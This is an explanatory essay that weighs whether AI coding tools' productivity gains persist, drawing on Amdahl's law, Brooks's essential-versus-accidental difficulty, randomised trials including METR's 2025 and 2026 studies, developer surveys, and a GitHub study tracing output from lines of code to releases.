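# Will productivity gains from AI coding tools last? The human bottleneck in software development

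## The claim that people are the limit

AI coding tools write and change computer programs at a person's request. They run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, including code, and generate more of it. Software developers adopted these tools early, partly because code has a regular structure and partly because there was so much of it to train on. Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's own programs by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

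In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools increased the amount of code written far more than the output of finished programs. One explanation is that some steps in making software still need a person, and these steps, called human bottlenecks, limit total output once the others speed up. How large the gains from AI get and how long they last depend a good deal on whether that explanation is right.

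### How a feature gets made

Customers of a firm that sells invoicing software might ask for automatic reminders when a bill goes unpaid. Someone at the firm has to decide whether reminders are worth building and whether they should come before other requests. The team then needs a specification, a statement of what the program should do that is precise enough to build from and check against. It has to settle how many days pass before a reminder goes out, whether a customer who disputes the bill gets one, and who can switch reminders off. Teams often settle such points in conversation and write down only some of them.

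On GitHub, a website where teams store and coordinate their code, the team records the task as an "issue", discusses the requirements and hands it to a developer once people agree. The developer opens a branch, a parallel copy of the program, writes the code there and saves it in small reversible bundles called commits. When the work seems finished, the developer submits it as a pull request, a set of changes that needs approval before it joins the main program. Someone else reads the code (code review) and may ask for corrections. The team then merges the change into the main program. Later the firm publishes a release, a numbered version with a list of what is new, though customers may not notice the reminder setting.

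Demirer and colleagues divide the measurable part of this path into six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer combines the output of the one below, which takes additional effort from a person, an AI tool or both. The layers leave out the start of the path, because deciding what to build produces no commit, and the end, because a release may have no users.

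### Three generations of tools

GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, in June 2022. It was a code completion tool that suggested the next piece of code as the developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored each suggestion.

Coding agents spread from early 2025. With an interactive agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, the developer describes a task in writing. The agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the program and its tests, and corrects what fails, while the developer watches, approves the changes and stays responsible for them. An autonomous agent does the same work alone. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, and it works on a remote machine, opens a draft pull request and notifies the developer when it finishes. The two types overlap, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

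Whether people are the bottleneck depends on how far each tool reaches along the path from lines of code to releases. Code completion helps only with lines of code. An interactive agent produces code and files, and helps a person with commits and pull requests. An autonomous agent produces the pull request itself. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, no generation of tools contributes to the last two layers, projects and releases.

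### The claim and the reply

Someone can believe that people are the limit and still think very highly of the models. Suppose AI can already write most of the code that anyone asks for, which is close to true in places. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, told Platformer in *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that coding is solved for the kind of work he does, on small and fairly new programs, but not yet for customers with very large, complicated ones. If AI can write most code, the firm with the unpaid invoices gets the code for its reminder feature in an hour, but several things must still happen before a customer is satisfied.

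Two product builders writing for the technical publisher O'Reilly in mid-2026 argue that product decisions, design reviews, testing, legal compliance and release procedures held up software releases, and that writing first drafts of code never did. They say AI now pushes more half-finished work into those same steps.

The feature also has to be usable. Requests to an agent usually describe what a program should do but not how fast, accessible or pleasant it should be. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 essay by a programmer with nearly 15 years' experience, points out that developers learn those expectations on the job and rarely write them down. Many of them involve trade-offs, such as whether a simpler design is worth a slightly longer wait, and an agent without that background has to guess.

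The team also has to agree on how to work. In interviews for Engineering Enablement's *Why aren't AI productivity gains higher?*, developers described colleagues split into camps for and against AI, and workplaces where nobody felt comfortable suggesting changes to the review process.

Somebody also has to read the code. The programmer Ronacher (2026) observes in *The Final Bottleneck* that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, and that agents have reversed this. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. He also hears complaints from people inside companies that they cannot keep up with the pace they have set themselves.

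All of this evidence is testimony, and Engineering Enablement quotes an unstated number of unnamed developers. Essays and interviews like these are good evidence that the delays exist but poor evidence of how much they reduce output.

The rival claim is that most of these are limits of a particular year's models and shrink as models improve. Models have improved quickly. In March 2024 a Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Anthropic puts the figure at an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. By November 2026 METR, which measures this, estimated that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, using a new and harder set of tasks.

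Judgement is harder to measure, but Anthropic has tried. Its staff collected 129 moments from research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the session up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because the staff picked moments where the human had done badly, neither figure shows that models have better judgement than researchers in general. The rise over five months is more telling, and Anthropic suggests from it that "research taste" may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. Models could acquire unwritten knowledge too. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* concedes that agents may eventually take in a company's entire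 history of code, messages and documents, and so learn most of what its employees know.

The disagreement is about which limits would remain even if models became as able as the people they work for. Two good candidates are accountability and customer feedback. Ronacher argues that as long as a person answers for a program, that person has to understand it, and can do so only at human speed. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* points out, against its own optimistic scenario, that even a company with no employees would learn what its market wants only as fast as people try things and react. Better models do not remove either limit on their own. Most of the other limits do depend on model ability, and for those the rival claim looks strong.

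### Amdahl's law

The usual argument for a human limit is a piece of arithmetic from computer design. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes this many times faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a feature takes 100 hours and 30 of them go on coding, tripling the speed of coding cuts those 30 hours to 10 and the total to 80. The feature is then finished 100/80 = 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the other 70 hours would remain, and the feature would be finished 1.43 times as fast. No coding tool can exceed that speedup unless the other 70 hours shrink.

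| Coding's share of the work | Coding three times faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 10.00 |

The ceiling on productivity gains depends on how much of developers' time goes to coding, and estimates vary widely. *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, put coding at about 11% of the working week, compared with 12% for meetings and communication, 9% for debugging and 5% for pull requests and review. Cherny guesses that typing code used to fill half his day. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) attributes much of the variation to definitions, with surveys that use fine-grained categories finding 11 to 16% and a broad definition that includes debugging and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) giving more than 60%. The narrow figure is about right for code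 completion, but agents also debug and refactor, so a larger share fits them better and their ceiling is higher. Another O'Reilly article puts coding at 20% of the job and concludes that eliminating it yields a 20% speedup, but removing a fifth of the hours makes the whole job 1.25 times as fast, a 25% speedup.

The law leaves out changes in each step's share of the work and in the time the other steps take. After the first tripling of coding speed, coding takes 10 hours of 80, so tripling its speed again makes the whole project only 1.09 times faster. If 10 of the original 100 hours went on review, and AI-written code takes twice as long to check, the total is 90 hours instead of 80, and the speedup drops from 1.25 to 1.11. If instead a working prototype, ready in an afternoon, removes 20 hours of meetings and redesign, the total is 60 hours, and the speedup rises to 1.67.

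People also reorganise around a bottleneck. Ronacher recalls the British textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn the constraint, faster spinning then required better fibre, and producers eventually had to automate cotton production too. People also take on different work. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people with more computing power tackle bigger problems, so the part of the work that benefits grows. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have started it without AI. Amdahl's formula doesn't account for such work, because it compares two ways of doing the same job.

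A more general formula shows where the real disagreement lies. Demirer and colleagues suppose that AI multiplies the output of one step by A while people put the same effort as before into the next step. Output at that next step then rises by a factor of

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily the step depends on the previous step's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another, in this case code for human attention. At σ = 0.5 the expression is exactly Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p. If θ is 0.3 and the supply of code grows without limit, output rises to at most 1.13 times its original level when σ is 0.25, 1.43 times when σ is 0.5 and about 25 times when σ is 0.9. When σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling.

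The claim that people are the limit therefore assumes both that σ is well below 1 and that the human effort in the formula stays necessary and scarce. Those who make the rival claim mainly dispute the second assumption. The formula cannot settle this dispute because it treats human effort as fixed, a simplification that Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. Real developers would shift some of their hours from typing to reviewing.

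### Brooks and the part that is not typing

The idea goes back to *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), which divided the difficulties of software into the essential and the accidental. Essential difficulty lies in working out what data the program handles, how the pieces relate, and what should happen in every case. Accidental difficulty lies in expressing all that in a programming language and fitting it to a machine. The great advances up to then, such as programming languages closer to human notation, had removed accidental difficulty. The last row of the table above shows Brooks's arithmetic. Unless accidental work still took more than nine-tenths of all effort, eliminating it could not make developers ten times as productive, and Brooks doubted that its share was nearly that large.

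He thought the hardest part was "deciding precisely what to build". He wrote that clients do not know what they want and cannot fully specify a modern program before they have tried some versions of it. The invoicing firm, for example, may not realize until a customer calls to complain that reminders should stop once half the bill is paid.

Brooks also considered artificial intelligence and "automatic programming", which meant generating a program from a statement of the problem, and expected little from either. He agreed with the computer scientist David Parnas that, in most cases, a person has to spell out the method of solution as well as the problem. He knew of exceptions, such as sorting, but found it hard to imagine how they could generalise to ordinary software. That part of his argument is now out of date, since engineers at Anthropic give Claude a goal and let it choose the method.

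Brooks's point about specification has held up better, though it is a weaker argument against AI than people who cite him tend to assume. His own remedy was to build rough prototypes quickly, show them to clients and grow the program from there. Agents can build prototypes very quickly, so they may shorten the essential work as well as the accidental. That works only if someone examines the prototype carefully. *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise* warned in early 2025 that people might instead ask for what they think they need, run the result without understanding it, and build further code on top.

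### Four meanings of "persist"

A question about whether the gains persist can mean any of the following:

1. The speedup per task holds. A developer who finishes a given change sooner with AI this year will still do so next year.
2. The speedup reaches finished software, as more or better releases that people use.
3. The gain survives its own side effects. Agents that patch code without seeing the whole can leave a program harder to change, and developers who stop solving problems themselves may lose the skill.
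4. The gain keeps growing as models improve.

The answers can differ. A developer might save hours on every task for years while the firm releases nothing extra. A firm might also release twice as much for six months, then slow down to make repairs. Evidence on one question rarely applies to another, and its value depends heavily on how the researchers collected it.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use the tool, or on which tasks. The choice doesn't depend on skill or enthusiasm, so on average the two groups differ only in whether the tool is allowed, and a gap in results too large to be due to luck is the tool's effect. Trials suit the question about single tasks, but they tend to be short, and they run into problems when developers refuse to work without AI.

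A difference-in-differences study uses records of ordinary work to compare the change among adopters with the change over the same months among people who have not adopted the tool. If adopters go from 10 to 16 pull requests a month and the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 4 pull requests a month. The method relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which researchers check by comparing the groups' trends in the months before adoption.

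Another problem by 2025 was that a developer with no visible AI use might be using it privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They also ran the same procedure on coding tools without AI to see whether it produced false gains. This matching still cannot fully rule out that a developer took up an agent because a big project was about to start, and would have written more code that month anyway.

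## Randomised trials of AI coding tools

Since 2022, researchers have run randomised trials of AI coding tools with freelancers, employees of large firms and experienced contributors to open-source projects. Developers with AI finished in less than half the time of those without it in one trial, but took about a fifth longer in another. The difference has a lot to do with the kind of task, how well the developers knew the code, and which year's tools they used.

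### Code completion, 2022 to 2024

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. Each had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that read the text of a request, returned the right reply and passed twelve automatic tests. The researchers gave Copilot to 45 of the freelancers, chosen at random, and paid everyone between $20 and $160, depending on speed. Among the 35 in each group who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. Peng and colleagues call this 55.8% faster, but 55.8% is the reduction in time, which means the Copilot group worked 2.26 times as fast. Because the sample was so small, a time saving anywhere from 21% to 89% would fit the data.

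The task suited Copilot because it was short, it needed no knowledge of an existing program, and the public code that language models learn from contains many similar servers. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a task closer to their normal work. Each had to modify ten unfamiliar files, totalling 474 lines of code, so that an invented product would log its messages to Google's storage system, and then get the tests to pass. Half of them could use three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to fit its new context, and one that edits code from a written instruction. They took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for the others. After adjusting for seniority and how many hours a day each engineer normally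 codes, the researchers estimated a time saving of 21%, but the data were consistent with anything from 40% less time to 3% more. The researchers acknowledge that they were testing their own company's tools.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied ordinary work rather than set tasks. They analysed trials of Copilot that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer had run for their own purposes in 2022 and 2023, with 4,867 developers. Microsoft and Accenture gave access to a random group of staff and made the rest wait. The manufacturer invited everyone in random order. The researchers counted pull requests per week.

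Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks, and reminders five months later raised the figure to 42.5%. Comparing the two groups directly would mix users with non-users, so the researchers divided the difference in output by the difference in use. For example, if offering Copilot raises a group's pull requests by 10%, and 40% of the group use it because of the offer, the effect on those users is about 25%.

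The pooled estimate from the trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturer was 26% more pull requests among users, with a standard error of 10 points, so the plausible range runs from about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's estimate (27%) is distinguishable from zero on its own. Accenture's was 18% and the manufacturer's 54%, both with very wide margins of error. A typical Microsoft developer completed less than one pull request a week, and none in most weeks, which makes a change in the average hard to detect. Accenture had abandoned another trial after a layoff that hit 42% of the participants, and including its poor data lowers the pooled estimate to 21%.

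These trials could not show whether anybody finished more software. Peng and colleagues measured the time until the code passed its tests, and Paradis and colleagues measured it until the engineer last touched the editor. Neither trial required participants to decide what the program should do, review it or release it. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which come closer to measuring finished software because a co-worker reviews each one. They found no sign that quality fell at Microsoft, where reviewers approved about 10% more of the requests they saw. At Accenture, though, the success rate of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by about 17%.

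A developer can also split the same work into more pull requests, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more output. Reviewing pull requests takes colleagues' time. If some of those colleagues were in the comparison group, extra requests from Copilot users would have slowed them down and made Copilot look more effective than it was.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation, wanted a trial that used real work and an outcome measure that AI could not inflate. Its study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects were on average ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had on average worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

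Each developer listed real jobs waiting in the project, such as bugs and requested features, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because developers defined each job before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller jobs.

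On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. For both kinds of task, they recorded their screens, submitted each finished change to the project's normal review, and reported the hours they had spent, including time on corrections reviewers requested.

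The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Some tasks were harder than others, so the researchers estimated the effect with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time due to AI is exp(β) − 1. The regression adjusts for F because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, where the average forecast was 116 minutes, against 106 in the other group. Tasks with AI took 19% longer with this adjustment (95% interval 2% to 39%) and 34% longer without it.

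Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They thought a task that takes two hours without AI took about 96 minutes with it, when it took about 143. The researchers also asked for predictions from 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, who expected savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take tracked actual times reasonably well, with correlations of about 0.6, so their error was specific to the effect of AI.

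The slowdown persists under several checks. For tasks with screen recordings, it is 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the developers' own reports. Developers who finished every task they had committed to were 21% slower with AI. Under extreme assumptions about the tasks that nobody had yet reviewed, the estimate ranges from 14% to 23%. However, the study had only sixteen developers, all of whom knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues say their result does not show that AI slows down most developers.

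### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes. They found evidence for five, could not settle nine, and found evidence against six: an unfamiliar editor, cheating or not using AI when allowed, abandoned tasks, the way they measured time, the choice of statistical method, and outdated models. The table sorts the other 14 by where the cause lies.

| Where | Possible cause | Verdict | Main evidence |
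|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Too much faith in AI | Likely | Developers still believed in a 20% saving afterwards |
| Human | Deep knowledge of the project | Likely | Larger slowdown on tasks they knew well |
| Human | Using AI more because of the study | Unclear | Some admitted it, but others were slower too |
| Human | Doing more than the task required | Unclear | 47% more code per forecast hour, possibly by chance |
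| Human | Preferring ease to speed | Unclear | 69% kept using Cursor after the study |
| Human | Little practice with the tools | Unclear | No clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours |
| Codebase | Size and complexity | Likely | Developers reported stray edits and failed large changes |
| Codebase | Knowledge that nobody wrote down | Likely | AI missed reasons for odd-looking code |
| Model and tool | Unreliable output | Likely | Developers accepted under 44% of what the AI generated |
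| Model and tool | Waiting for output | Unclear | About 4% of working time |
| Model and tool | Weak prompting and little computation per request | Unclear | Earlier trials with speedups used little computation too |
| Model and tool | Poorer first pull requests | Unclear | 15 minutes of work after review, against 9 |
| Study design | Tasks shorter than usual | Unclear | Developers called them normal but on the small side |
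| Study design | Developers chose the order of tasks | Unclear | No reports of a pattern |

The study was too small to separate these causes from each other, so the verdicts on them are suggestive at best. Neither of the likely human causes, the developers' knowledge of their projects and their excessive faith in AI, is a human bottleneck. Their knowledge made them fast without AI, which left AI less to add. One developer said that on a specialised part of the code "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Too much faith in AI slows developers down only where AI is the slower method, so it would do little harm with a better tool.

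The codebase also adds work. A developer who has spent five years on a million lines of code knows why a strange line has to stay. One participant described a case where the model did not know that an odd piece of code kept the program compatible with older data, which would have been hard to explain to it. Four of the five likely causes therefore involve a gap between what the developer knew or could do and what the model knew or could do.

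Checking AI output accounted for only part of the extra time. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line that AI wrote, and all said they had to modify its code, but in the recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on tasks with AI. Without that work, those tasks would still have taken roughly 8% longer than tasks without AI. Developers also spent time writing requests, waiting and sitting idle, and some reverted everything after an hour and did the job by hand.

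In early tests on some of the same projects, Becker and colleagues found that agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right. But they tended to miss standards that experienced contributors take for granted, leaving out documentation and important tests and breaking the project's style rules.

### The repetition

METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the original trial, and the 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the original trial. Open-source developers had also changed how they worked as agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread during 2025.

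The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither speedup is statistically significant. METR also considers the data an unreliable guide to the real effect.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because random assignment would have barred them from using AI on half their tasks. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The missing developers and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so the estimates are probably too low.

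Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, because doing them without it would be too painful, the total for the seven tasks left in the study falls from 14 hours to 12.5, a saving of 11%.

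METR thinks the lower pay made this worse, since $50 an hour is less compensation for giving up a tool developers like. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were ones that would have taken longer, the completed tasks make work without AI look faster than it is, which again understates the gain from AI.

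The direction of the bias from parallel work is less clear. A developer who works on something else while an agent runs might report the whole wait as time spent on the task, which makes AI look slow, or only the minutes spent supervising the agent, which makes it look fast. Developers also told METR that the quality of finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. The time saved understates AI's benefit if it led them to write more of these, but overstates it if they accepted worse code as a result.

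METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. I trust the direction of that judgement more than any figure for how much too low the estimates are, because nobody has data on the missing tasks.

### What developers believe about their speed

With its trial design in difficulty, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Asked with the same wording about each year, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

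Speed increases more than value because people take on different work when some tasks become faster. METR's example is a researcher who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. By a naive count, the researcher worked 3.9 times as fast that week, though the website may be worth very little. Epoch AI, a research group, makes the same point about its own estimates of engineering time saved. Without AI, engineers would build less or build differently, so the time needed to reproduce their output by hand exaggerates the gain. METR (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to estimate the time that seven of its own staff had saved in January 2026. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it, and the researcher who made them considered them a soft upper limit on the true gain.

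The 2025 trial is the best reason for caution about the survey. Its developers had forecast a 24% saving in time, equivalent to working 1.32 times as fast, but METR found that they slowed down. A year later, the survey's respondents, mostly different people in a wider range of jobs, recalled a gain of 1.3 times for the month of the trial, which is close to the developers' forecast and not to METR's measurement.

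METR's employees, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they have corrected their guesses or overcorrected them. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value. The sample is also weak, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. The rise from 1.3 to 2 would still suggest a real increase if people exaggerated by about the same factor every year, but nobody has shown that they do.

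Developers sometimes underestimate the gain. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial estimated the gain from Copilot at 35%, well under the measured figure. But those who had worked without Copilot, and had only watched a one-minute video about it, also estimated 35%. People seem to have learned little from using the tool about how much it helped. The METR developers' estimates also changed little, from 24% before the work to 20% after it.

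The same gap appears across the wider literature. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), self-reports are the most common evidence on developer productivity. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants, which measured productivity and related outcomes in 187 different ways. The 27 studies that set out to measure productivity itself produced 167 results, of which 63% were positive, 23% showed no effect, 10% were negative and the rest were mixed. Results based on developers' perceptions were positive 71% of the time, compared with 55% for those based on objective evidence. Some questionnaires cannot identify a slowdown, because disagreeing with "My productivity is improved" could mean either a slowdown or no change.

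METR's 2025 trial is in the minority in that review, and it is also unusual in combining real tasks, random assignment and measured time. The other studies' results on time are almost all positive. The main exceptions are how long a pull request waits for review and how long it takes to be merged, the two measures that depend most on another person, where the findings conflict. Most of the 27 studies consisted of a single session and only six ran for long, so the literature provides little evidence on whether gains last.

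### Was the model the limit in early 2025?

If similar developers working on similar projects went from slower with AI to probably faster within a year, then the quality of models and tools was holding them back at the start. The ten returning developers provide the closest test of this. They went from 19% slower to 18% faster, a change of about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They knew their projects at least as well as before, and large old programs rarely become much smaller or simpler in a year. Models had improved, as METR's estimates of the length of task they can complete also indicate, and tools had moved from an editor with an assistant towards more independent agents.

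Practice could also explain the change, since the developers had had months more of it with AI. In the 2025 trial, practice made no visible difference up to 50 hours, but the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor did work faster with it. Becker and colleagues also suggest that people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if the tools had not improved. Finally, the comparison is between all 16 original developers and the ten who came back. If AI had slowed the other six most, their absence would explain part of the change, though METR's experience suggests that the people who refused to take part were mainly those who liked AI.

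The 47 new developers gained only 4%, less than the returning group, even though some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where Becker and colleagues had expected AI to help more. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, and the new developers may have withheld more of their best tasks. Still, if the size and age of the code had been the main obstacle, the new developers should have gained more than the returning group.

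On this evidence, model and tool quality was probably a binding limit on these developers in early 2025, with practice perhaps a smaller factor. The two product builders writing for O'Reilly cite the 2025 slowdown first in arguing that coding was never the limit. The trial is poor support for that, because AI slowed the coding tasks themselves, before any product decision or release procedure could cause delay, and the most likely reasons were weaknesses in the AI. They also take the developers' refusal to work without AI as a sign that people lose the ability to do so, but the comments METR collected suggest reluctance more than inability.

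These trials also cannot show that people have since become the bottleneck. In the METR trial, most of the steps that might hold up a firm happened before timing began. Developers had already decided what to work on, split it into tasks of about two hours, and learned over several years what the project's reviewers would accept.

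## From code to releases among 100,000 GitHub developers

Unlike the randomised trials, GitHub's public records cover every step from lines of code to releases. Demirer and colleagues used these records to follow developers who took up AI tools between 2022 and 2025. Their estimates for code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents add up to 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

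The study attributes the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. The shrinkage is hard to dispute, but the explanation depends on an assumption about how developers spend their time. The study also defines "projects" and "releases" more narrowly than the words suggest.

### Finding adopters and their matches

Microsoft supplied confidential records of who subscribed to Copilot and who used its agents. Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of the three researchers are paid research consultants for Microsoft. Other tools leave traces in public code. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, so the researchers dated adoption from a developer's first change to such a file. Codex works on branches whose names begin with "codex/", and GitHub's autonomous agent opens pull requests under its own account.

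The resulting sample included about 14,000 developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only code completion, and about 121,000 adoptions of agents in 2025. Developers who adopted several agents count more than once. Many of the developers wrote code only occasionally. Before adoption, the typical agent user made two or three commits a week.

The researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had not visibly adopted any of the tools. Among the developers who qualified, they picked the one whose number of commits over the previous eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's. For tools identified from subscription records, they matched by week instead of by day and also required both people to have made a commit that week. The pull request requirement matters because people tend to take up a new tool when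 they are busy, so the comparison developer has to be busy too.

Going back a year keeps private AI users out of the comparison. It also avoids comparing adopters with developers who still had no AI tool in 2025. Those developers may have been losing interest in coding, and adopters would have looked productive next to them.

The researchers then divided each developer's weekly output by that person's average over the eleven weeks before adoption, and subtracted the match's figure from the adopter's. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10, and the match goes from 4 to 5, the adopter is at 2.5 times their earlier average and the match is at 1.25 times, so the estimated effect is 125%. The headline figures are averages over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment heavily at first. In the week they adopted an agent, developers' own commits rose by 259%.

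This method gives every developer equal weight. A developer who goes from 1 commit to 2 gains 100%, and one who goes from 100 to 110 gains 10%. Their average gain is 55%, although together they produce only 11% more commits.

### What rose, and by how much

The table shows the percentage change in weekly output in weeks 21 to 30. Its last two rows cover tools without AI, which the researchers used to test their method.

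| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 228 | 51 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Interactive agents | 741 | 187 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| Autonomous agents | 658 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 14 | no estimate |
| All three added up | 1,628 | 290 | 179 | 148 | 53 | 30 |
| Docker (no AI) | 183 | 68 | 23 | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| GitHub Pro (no AI) | 179 | 26 | 14 | −23 | 4 | 8 |

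Developers with interactive agents produced more than eight times as many lines of code as before, relative to their matches, and 20% more releases. Code completion follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The totals need some care because the study didn't follow any one group of developers through all three generations of tools. Demirer and colleagues add an estimate from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 to estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025, assuming that the effect of each new kind of tool comes on top of the effects of earlier ones.

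There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they cannot issue releases themselves and because a release combines everyone's work. The 20% figure for interactive agents probably already includes some of the autonomous agents' contribution, because it pools four groups of adopters, two of which also used autonomous agents.

A "project" is a repository, where GitHub stores the code of one program. The researchers counted how many repositories a developer contributed to in a week, which measures how widely people spread their work, not how many programs they finished.

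The study measured releases by counting how many of the repositories a developer had contributed to in the past twelve weeks issued at least one release that week. A developer who works on more repositories will therefore tend to score more releases even if no program ships faster. Interactive agents raised the number of repositories by 26%, which could account for much of the 20% rise in releases. The measure can also miss real gains because it ignores how much each release contains. A team that ships every second Friday would score the same if it put twice as many features into each version.

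The release estimates also cover only about 12% of the agent adopters in the commit estimates. The calculation divides by a developer's earlier output, so it drops anyone whose projects had no release in the eleven weeks before adoption. This excludes people who published their first program thanks to an agent. Part of the gap between commits and releases may therefore come from comparing different people.

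The largest gains went to the least active developers. Among adopters of interactive agents, commits rose 217% for the quarter with the fewest commits and 62% for the quarter with the most. The researchers also split developers into tenths on each measure and compared each tenth's total output. The most active tenth made 12% more commits and had no more releases than before. If the most active developers produce most of the software that people rely on, total output has risen much less than the averages in the table.

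### Did the gains hold?

AI tools still increased commits after 30 weeks, but the effects of two of the three types had shrunk substantially. The effect of code completion fell from 61% in the first ten weeks to 36% in the last ten, and the effect of autonomous agents fell from 85% to 34%. Most of both declines came by week 20. The effect of interactive agents fell from 115% to 90%, then rose to 109%.

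The trend behind that last figure differed by product. The gain from Copilot's interactive agent shrank from 107% to 43%, while the gain from Claude Code fell from 186% to 140% and then rose to 199%. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, so that weeks since adoption line up with calendar dates. These early adopters' gain declined and then levelled off while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. People who took up code completion in mid-2022 used the same model throughout the period studied, and their gain did not grow. The researchers conclude that the increase came more from better models than from practice. That seems plausible, though it depends heavily on one jump at the end of the period.

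The analysis ends in early February 2026, so weeks 21 to 30 include only people who adopted an agent by about early September 2025. The headline figures therefore describe fairly early adopters using models that are now about a year old or older.

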